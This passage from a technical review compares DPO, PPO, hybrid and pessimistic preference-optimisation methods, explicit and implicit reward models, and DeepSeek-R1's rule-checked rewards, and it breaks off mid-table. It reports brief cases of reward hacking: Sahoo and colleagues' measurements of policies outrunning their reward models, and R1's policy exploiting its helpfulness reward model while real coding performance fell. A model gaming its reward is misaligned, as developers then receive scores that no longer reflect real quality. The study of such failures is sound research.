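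The gap was larger in the code competitions. Xu and colleagues trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the models generated 1,000 programs and submitted ten that had passed the public tests. The fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. The model trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none after one pass through the data and generated many meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO reached 3.2%.

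This result provides no evidence about learned reward models, because PPO's reward came from running the programs. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise. The same tests labelled the pairs for iterative DPO, so poor labels can't explain its failure.

PPO's success also depended on careful tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the starting model solved 38.6% and a basic version of PPO only 18.0%. Normalising the reward signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the tuned version did no better than the starting model. The models date from 2023, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong with fixed pairs than of how large the gap would be today.

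### A penalty that needs fresh samples

Because its explicit reward model can score any response, RLHF can sample responses to unlabelled prompts and train on them. It can also estimate its KL penalty from the current policy's samples. Offline DPO does neither and computes its log-ratios only for responses in the dataset.

If the reference model in the three-response example gives C once in a million answers, the policy that gives C 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 12.2 nats, and the policy that always gives A has a divergence of 0.7 nats. The DPO loss is the same for both. PPO would sample C from the first policy in nine answers out of ten and subtract 13.7 times beta from the reward each time.

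Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalized this difference as a theorem about coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the data, and measure a policy's coverage by the largest ratio, over all responses, of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Offline methods such as DPO and IPO need this ratio to be bounded for every policy the network could represent, whereas RLHF needs it to be bounded only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

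Their counterexample avoids an assumption they criticise in Xu and colleagues' version, that errors in the learned reward can be arbitrarily large. The reference model again produces only A and B, but the implicit rewards of both are now 0.01 too low. At beta = 0.1, this makes their probabilities about 9.5% lower than they should be, and the missing probability goes to C. This doesn't change the DPO loss, because the gap between A and B is still correct. The same error in an explicit reward model would do no harm, because RLHF's optimal policy rescales the probabilities of A and B to add up to one.

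RLHF's advantage depends on a bounded reward. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference model once the penalty is included, so beta times its KL divergence can't exceed the possible gain in reward. If all scores lie between −R and R, this gives

KL(policy, reference) ≤ 2R / beta

Without a bound on the scores, an explicit reward model could rate C so highly that RLHF would fail too. Developers often bound the scores by clipping or normalising them, but the resulting limit on KL divergence can be loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and beta = 0.1, the policy can diverge from the reference model by up to 20 nats, about twice the divergence at which OpenAI's summarisation models typically began to get worse. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy with limited KL divergence can still give some responses vastly more often than the reference model.

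#### Adding the penalty without a reward model

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from fresh, unlabelled responses:

loss = DPO loss + λ × KL(policy, reference)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. HyPO needs no reward model or value network, so comparing it with DPO isolates one benefit of fresh samples. GPT-4 judged the Reddit summaries, and each figure is an average over three runs.

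| | Win rate | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO produced better summaries than DPO, and its policies stayed closer to the reference model, but its win rates were below those other researchers had reported for PPO. In general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the starting model, while DPO scored below it.

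### Online and offline training with the same loss

Comparisons between PPO and DPO change both the algorithm and the source of the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changed only the source, using the IPO loss throughout. An 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied gold labels for pairs of responses in four public datasets. Offline training used these labelled pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller proxy model, which then labelled new pairs from the current policy, so both approaches started from the same information about preferences.

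Online training gave better results at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though quality eventually fell under both approaches. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning does not explain the difference.

Online training's advantage could come from broader coverage, since it produces many responses that the original data lack. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of side-by-side chat comparisons, where they came close to online performance. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, so the responses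 need not come from exactly the current policy.

Training on better responses did not close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues generated pairs of responses with the final online policy, which performed very well, and gave them gold labels. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model, because the policy could then learn from differences among responses it was already likely to give.

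These findings don't necessarily conflict with Song and colleagues' emphasis on coverage, because the theorem and the experiment address different questions. The theorem concerns what any policy that fits its data well could do, whichever one training produces. The experiment shows that the order of the data affects which policy training produces. With fresh pairs, each update compares responses the current policy is likely to write, and IPO's squared loss restrains changes in their probabilities. In shuffled data, many pairs come from policies unlike the current one.

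The loss function also matters. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy only on the winner of each pair, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came much closer to online performance on two of three tasks, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly.

### Online DPO needs a new source of labels

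Developers can apply the same idea to DPO by having the current policy write new pairs of responses during training, but those pairs then need labels. *SAIL* (2026), which concerns image generators, describes two solutions from work on language models. In online AI feedback, a separate language model picks the better of two fresh responses. Other methods pick using the DPO model's own implicit reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a third approach, in which a model writes its own prompts and responses, then grades the responses on a five-point scale.

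The first solution brings back a scorer, whose mistakes can enter training through the labels. In the online experiments of *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter preference model labelled new responses in each of three rounds, and half of an existing preference dataset supplied further pairs. The policy learns from the preference model's choices on responses that people never judged, although it never maximises that model's score directly.

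A policy that labels its own responses needs no outside scorer, but it gets no new information about what people prefer. If its implicit reward favours long answers, it will label the longer of two new responses as better, and training on that label will strengthen the bias. Human labels would avoid this, but they would have to be collected throughout training.

### Pessimistic methods

Sampling and labelling during training are expensive, so some researchers have tried to make offline training safer. Their methods are pessimistic in that they discourage the model from giving responses whose quality can't be judged from the data.

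Rashidinejad and Tian explain why a few comparisons can be worse than none. A poor response whose reward is 1 point below a good one's still wins 27% of comparisons between them. When the data contain only one such comparison, a chance win can lead the policy to favour the poor response. A chance loss can likewise lead it to abandon a good response that the reference model already gave. They prove that DPO, IPO and SimPO can fail in both ways, with a probability of at least about 10%, even when the data cover the best responses well or the starting policy is already the best one available.

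#### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes a change to DPO's implicit reward. Write z for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. DPO's implicit reward is beta × log z, and chi-squared preference optimization replaces it with

beta × (z + log z)

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) replaces the log z in DPO's objective with z + log z, where z is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It also clips the gap between the two responses' rewards to a fixed range. The added z comes from chi-squared divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does. For example, take a response whose reward is 1 point higher than that of a response whose probability has not changed. At beta = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy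 can multiply the higher-reward response's probability by about 22,000, while χPO's can multiply it by only 8.8. An error in a rare response's estimated reward therefore does much less damage.

The method's guarantee depends mainly on how well the data cover the best policy, whereas DPO needs coverage of every policy. The guarantee also assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that the method can fail in the same two ways as DPO when the data come from other models.

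#### POWER-DL

The proposed method has two parts. The first, POWER, looks for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward function that fits the preference data. It replaces the KL penalty with a form of entropy that encourages varied answers and gives less weight to long ones. In practice, POWER resembles SimPO with an extra term that raises the probability of preferred responses. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy the data cover.

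The second part, dynamic labels, protects good responses that lost by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian let each pair's label move during training towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy. If the data contain few comparisons of two responses, the label reaches that value before the policy has changed much, so the policy keeps its original preference. If they contain many, the policy learns the observed win rate first. The proof covers a simple case in which each response has its own parameter and the same pair can recur. Most pairs in language-model data occur only once, so the method has to rely on the network generalising from similar pairs.

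Rashidinejad and Tian compared the methods on Llama-3-8B models. Some runs used existing responses, mostly from other models. Others used responses that the starting model had written, with an explicit reward model choosing the best and worst. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Prompts and responses | DPO | Chi-squared | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5% | 11.1% | 31.5% |
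| HelpSteer2, starting model's responses | 40.9% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, starting model's responses | 44.2% | 44.3% | 49.0% |

Chi-squared preference optimization did much worse than DPO on existing responses and about as well or slightly better on the starting model's own responses, as expected from its assumption. POWER-DL scored highest in every row, but pessimism may not fully explain its lead. In the first row, SimPO, which also divides by length but has no pessimistic term, scored 25.4%, more than halfway from DPO's score to POWER-DL's. POWER without dynamic labels scored 29.6%.

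### Conservative training before online training

Developers often follow offline training with online training against a learned reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, a June workshop paper, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies kept closer to their reference model offline did more reward hacking online. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at betas of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, where a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then continued training online on school maths problems, with three small reward models supplying the reward. They measured reward hacking by adding up how far growth in the learned reward exceeded growth in accuracy, counting only the moments when it did. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of increasing beta.

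The evidence is weak. It covers only three values of beta, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Beta also set the strength of the penalty in the online stage, so the offline stage may not be responsible. By this measure, accuracy grew faster than the learned reward for most of training, so the totals reflect only brief episodes.

The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high beta makes the policy's answers less varied and therefore easier to push into the reward models' blind spots. But the three policies had almost identical entropy after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82, and in the proof in the paper's appendix, entropy rises with beta, while the argument requires it to fall. The result justifies testing the combination of offline and online training, but not yet choosing a smaller beta.

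### Which gains need a reward model

Fresh samples and an explicit reward model usually arrive together, as they do in PPO. Some of the methods tested so far have only one of them:

| | No separate scorer | Learned scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | DPO, POWER-DL | distillation, shuffled online pairs |
| Fresh responses | HyPO | PPO, most online DPO |

Fresh samples are enough to keep a policy from drifting unnoticed towards uncovered responses. HyPO, which uses fresh samples but no scorer, improved on DPO at a lower KL divergence. A scorer without fresh samples helped less. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, most of the advantage of online training disappeared when the same proxy-labelled pairs arrived in random order. Fisch and colleagues' distillation from a reward model beat DPO clearly on deliberately biased data but only slightly on ordinary data.

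A scorer adds a judgement of which fresh response is better. HyPO can hold the policy back from a new kind of answer, but it can't identify the new answer as an improvement, which may be why it still trailed PPO. People or automatic tests can supply this judgement instead of a learned reward model, as tests did in the code competitions. When a learned model supplies it, the model's errors on unfamiliar responses affect training again. No experiment has yet compared all four combinations using the same model and labels, so the size of each contribution remains uncertain.

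## Explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data

The quality of a finished policy depends on both how accurate the reward is and how well training uses it. To compare accuracy alone, researchers train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so that only the way of computing the reward differs. They then measure how often each reward ranks an unseen pair correctly.

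### A small gap in 2024

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of reward model using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Both kinds were trained on one dataset at a time (UltraFeedback, a set of chat comparisons called Arena, or Anthropic's dialogue data) and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of runs on the held-out pairs, but more than 90% of the time on the other datasets. There, the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

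It also fell behind when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses changed, to ones written by Llama-3-8B.

The gap affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, labeling the policy's new responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's. Both rewards were trained on the same dataset, UltraFeedback, so the extra gain did not come from new information about preferences.

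However, the DPO policies were trained for two passes through the data at a low learning rate, while the explicit models were trained for one pass at a higher rate. This difference could explain part of the 3% gap.

### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found larger gaps, in both directions. They trained each of six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, once as an explicit reward model and once as an implicit one. They tested the models on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, to change the wording but not the meaning, and on pairs of answers to mathematics and programming questions, to change the subject. They then repeated the experiment, training instead on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions.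 The figures are average accuracies.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | general chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

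Explicit models were much more accurate when the wording was new. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit rewards did little better than chance on mathematics from another source, where the explicit models were almost perfect. But implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback beat the explicit models by about 10 percentage points on mathematics and code, and were more accurate there than on held-out pairs from their own training set. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. In the last row, neither kind has a clear advantage because both were close to chance.

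These results qualify Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the explicit model is the safer choice on new data. Their tests mostly involved chat, summarization and question answering, and they left code generation and reasoning to later work. Which reward is more faithful seems to depend on what has changed since training.

Benchmarks of public models can't show whether explicit reward models are better than implicit ones, because the models differ in their training data. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 55.4 on average, while four explicit models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. Some or all of that gap could come from better preference data for the explicit models.

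### How a training step affects other responses

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the pair. Both kinds of model turn text into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They assumed that these representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns.

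An explicit model's reward is the dot product of the response's representation h with a list of weights. A training step adds a multiple of h(preferred) − h(rejected) to those weights, so for any new response

change in reward = s × h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where s combines the learning rate with the pair's weight in the gradient. If the new response's representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's, its reward rises, even if it shares no words with either.

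The implicit reward works differently. A language model has a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a possible next token by multiplying that token's row by the representation of the text so far. Suppose answers are one word long and raters prefer "Yes" to "No". A training step strengthens the row for "Yes" and weakens the row for "No", but it does not change the rows for "Sure" and "Never". The ratio between the probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" therefore stays the same. Their implicit rewards both started at zero, so they stay equal however long training lasts.

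Razin and colleagues proved that when both kinds of model can fit a training set of one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on tokens absent from that set. The explicit model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations separate good answers from bad ones.

For longer responses, the change in implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Each pair contributes the dot product of the representations of the text before the two tokens, times a coefficient. Let a be the token in the new response and b the one in the training response, and let p and q be the model's next-token probabilities at those two positions. The coefficient is

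(1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(v) × q(v)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The pairs with the preferred response count positively, and those with the rejected response count negatively.

Suppose that at both positions the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "No" 0.1. The sum is 0.42. If both tokens are "Yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the new response has "Sure" where the preferred one has "Yes", it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Training that favours "Yes" thus tends to lower the reward of "Sure", because a higher probability for one word leaves less for the other. Likewise, a response can gain reward if it says the same thing as a rejected one in different words.

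Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in a simple experiment. Their prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement, and they wrote four agreeing responses, labeled as preferred, and four disagreeing responses, labeled as rejected. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Training updated the whole network, so the effect does not depend on fixed representations.

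Two other differences did not explain the gap. It remained when the researchers trained explicit models on the representations of every token in a response instead of only the last, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

The result matters for the claim that direct methods avoid reward-model bias. A DPO policy has no separate reward network that could overrate a phrase, but its implicit reward can depend more on particular phrases than a separate network's would. A reward can also rank most pairs correctly and still favour length or flattery, and these experiments did not measure such biases.

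### Whether judging is easier than generating

Another explanation starts from the common observation that people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A DPO policy has to learn to write good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. An ICML 2025 workshop study, *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, found that generating good answers was generally harder than telling them from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective.

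*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) develops this into an argument about RLHF as a whole. It starts from the observation that training a reward model first usually helps in practice, although in theory it can only lose information. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the labels, and sampling from the policy adds none.

It also helped in their own experiments, which used Pythia models and the Reddit summaries. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used DPO for both routes. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with an explicit reward model, and trained on the best and worst. They trained the reward model from the same starting model on the same human comparisons. Online DPO still outperformed offline DPO by a clear margin,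 and it also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on those comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made optimisation easier. Explicit models also kept their advantage when all the training summaries came from one model, which suggests they aren't better only because they can absorb more varied data.

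Their own hypothesis is that a simple rule is often enough to judge an answer, even when the best policy under that rule is complicated. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, so an explicit reward model can find the rule from limited labels. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline DPO has to search all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

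The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Two tests agreed with it:

- For summaries of just two words, online training raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- When the standard of quality was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording reappears in the same order, online training brought no improvement. Judging by that standard requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it could simply copy it.

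The second test's result also has a simpler explanation. A reward model that isn't given the human summary will probably learn ROUGE-L badly, and ranking new summaries with a bad reward model would not help under any theory.

#### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward does not need a policy that can write good answers, because the reward depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, even if that probability remains tiny. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of giving a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ / beta).

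With δ = 1 and beta = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a policy whose implicit reward ranks every pair of answers correctly may solve it only once in 45 million attempts.

To test this, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no efficient general method for finding one. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs in which the preferred response was a valid cycle and the rejected one was not. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

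The test refutes the idea that an implicit reward must be inaccurate wherever good answers are hard to write, but not Swamy and colleagues' main claim, which concerns the answers that policies write after training. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may help explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF. A policy that recognises cycles but can't produce one is an extreme case of it.

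The theorem proves that an accurate implicit reward exists, but it doesn't show how many labels are needed to learn one. Swamy and colleagues argue that a simple judge takes fewer examples to learn. Sensitivity to wording alone also can't easily explain Swamy and colleagues' finding about two-word summaries, since Razin and colleagues prove failure for single-token responses. Both explanations may be right, since one concerns the accuracy of the reward and the other concerns the quality of the policy.

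An accurate explicit model would not automatically produce cycles either. RLHF with a reward gap of 1 and beta = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same 22,000, according to the formula for the optimal policy. To do better, developers would have to lower beta, enlarge the gap or start from a stronger model.

The workshop study's proposed remedy, removing the log-softmax from the implicit reward, fits the explanation based on wording. The log-softmax turns token scores into probabilities that add up to one and then takes their logs. Without it, only the first term of the coefficient in Razin and colleagues' formula would remain. "Sure" would no longer lose reward when "Yes" gained it, but it would not gain any either, so the reward would still not carry over to new words.

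### When a model is too limited to fit the truth

With unlimited labels and perfect training, model capacity alone can determine whether an explicit or an implicit reward model leads to the better policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* distinguishes four cases and judges each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
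|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't represent the optimum | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

If only the reward model is too limited, its mistakes carry over to the RLHF policy, and DPO avoids them by training directly on the labels. This is the clearest theoretical support for dropping the reward model. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF still learns the true reward and finds the best policy available, while DPO may produce a worse one. Collecting new, correctly labelled pairs doesn't always fix this. When both are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform them.

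Small experiments supported this. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) to give harmless answers, treating a public harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, but online DPO did better when they left the whole policy trainable and trained only the last part of the reward model.

In practice, either model can be the more limited one. InstructGPT's developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy with 175 billion parameters, which favours DPO. But at equal size the policy has the harder task, because it must assign value to each token before the answer is finished. Suppose that after a certain first word, the reference model goes on to write an answer worth 2 half the time and one worth 0 otherwise. The value the policy has to learn for that word is

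beta × log(0.5 × exp(2 / beta) + 0.5 × exp(0))

This value is 1.43 at beta = 1 and 1.93 at beta = 0.1. It depends on beta and on the probabilities the reference model assigns to responses, while an explicit reward model only has to learn the rewards, 2 and 0.

This can make DPO need more labels. Suppose only k of a response's d features affect its quality. In an artificial two-token task, the paper proves that an explicit reward model's squared error can shrink like k × log(d) / n with n comparisons, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d / n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the first expression is about a fourteenth of the second, ignoring constants. Razin and colleagues object that the proof needs unusual reward models and a fitting method designed for this task. However, with ordinary training on 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, explicit rewards were also more accurate than implicit ones when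 data were scarce.

#### Correcting DPO for a limited policy

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, propose a correction for the problem described earlier, in which the mix of pairs in the data causes DPO to make a limited policy worse.

In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy's probabilities for them are proportional to exp(t), exp(−t) and 1. The policy starts at t = 0, where it gives each answer a third of the time. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises t to make A more likely than C, which also makes B, the best answer, less likely. At beta = 10, t rises to about 0.1 and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. Poor coverage does not explain the drop, because the starting policy gives all three answers equally often.

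The correction, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts the offsets to patterns that would not change which policy is best. In the example, A and B must have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 explains most of their advantage over C, so t has to fit only the difference between A and B. This moves t to about −0.05 and raises the average reward to 1.02.

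Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. The correction therefore helps on a real model, but MMLU-Pro does not measure whether it makes the policy's preferences less biased.

### Values inherited from pretraining

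Some of an explicit reward model's errors come from the pretrained language model it is built from, rather than from its labels or capacity. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of base model affects the values reflected in the finished reward model's scores.

Researchers studied ten leading public reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used a psychologists' word list to compare the scores of agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of communion words, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included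 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models and none for Gemma-based models.

Differences in preference data can't explain this. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same 77,000 comparisons and settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training, then levelled off. Largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and that was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, which differed from both the others. One public pair of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method also preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

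This bias is plausibly linked to the strength that Razin and colleagues identified. An explicit model can evaluate wording it has never seen because it relies on representations from pretraining. Where the comparisons contain little information about freedom and love, those representations may determine how the model ranks them.

#### Whether implicit rewards escape

Christian and colleagues measured an implicit reward without training a model with DPO. They treated Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma and computed the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each token by how often the models would use it. "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model. These results show that the difference already exists in the language models, but not how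 DPO changes it.

Implicit rewards may partly avoid inheriting the base model's values, because they start at zero for every response, whatever those values are. An explicit reward model has no such starting point, so, as Christian and colleagues point out, the inherited values can enter RLHF twice, through the reference model and through the reward.

Suppose a base model outputs "Freedom" three times as often as "Love", and the labels carry no information about either word. If DPO leaves the two words' implicit rewards equal, the trained policy keeps the odds at 3 to 1. If an explicit reward model built on the same base inherits a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of "Freedom", RLHF at beta = 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(2), to about 22 to 1.

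The DPO policy in this example keeps its base model's values but does not amplify them. Real networks may still amplify them, because each update also depends on pretrained representations and can change the probabilities of words that no rater compared. Training Llama and Gemma with DPO on the same pairs and scoring the whole vocabulary with each implicit reward would show whether the gap returns.

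## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards checked by rules

DPO drops the separate reward model but still learns from preference labels. Developers can instead keep reinforcement learning and use a program to check each answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September.

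### What the rules check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The first depended on whether the final answer was right and the second on whether the model had put its reasoning between designated tags, so neither depended on the quality of the reasoning itself.

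The supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how DeepSeek checked the model's answers. For 26,000 mathematics questions, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model's solutions to coding competition problems had to pass hidden tests, and its bug fixes had to pass unit tests. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

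R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because policies tend to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation.

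However, a higher score doesn't prove that the model learned to reason from the rule-based reward. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes experiments in which random and even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. In those cases, training probably brought out abilities the model already had.

### How the group-relative update works

DeepSeek used the GRPO algorithm. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and each answer receives an advantage:

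advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them.

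GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of PPO's value network. When rules also replace the reward model, GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model, as DPO does.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed this step for that reason. Without it, the lone correct answer would have an advantage of 0.94, and each of the four correct answers would have an advantage of 0.75.

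### Where DeepSeek brought reward models back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its narrow training limited its writing and general question answering. To train R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage kept rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

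DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs rated by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek discarded pairs whose scores differed only slightly. To limit length bias, DeepSeek also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses comparable across the dataset. It trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

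Even with these precautions, the policy exploited the helpfulness model. The supplement shows the model's reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, which is a form of early stopping. DeepSeek's KL penalty was very weak. Beta was 0.001 in the first stage, and the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings.

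In the second stage, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard. Its AIME accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.1% to 79.8%. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard gains may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. However, after a correction for style, R1 also shared first place in January 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models.

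*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training continues.

### How rules compare with DPO

| | DPO | Reinforcement learning with rules |
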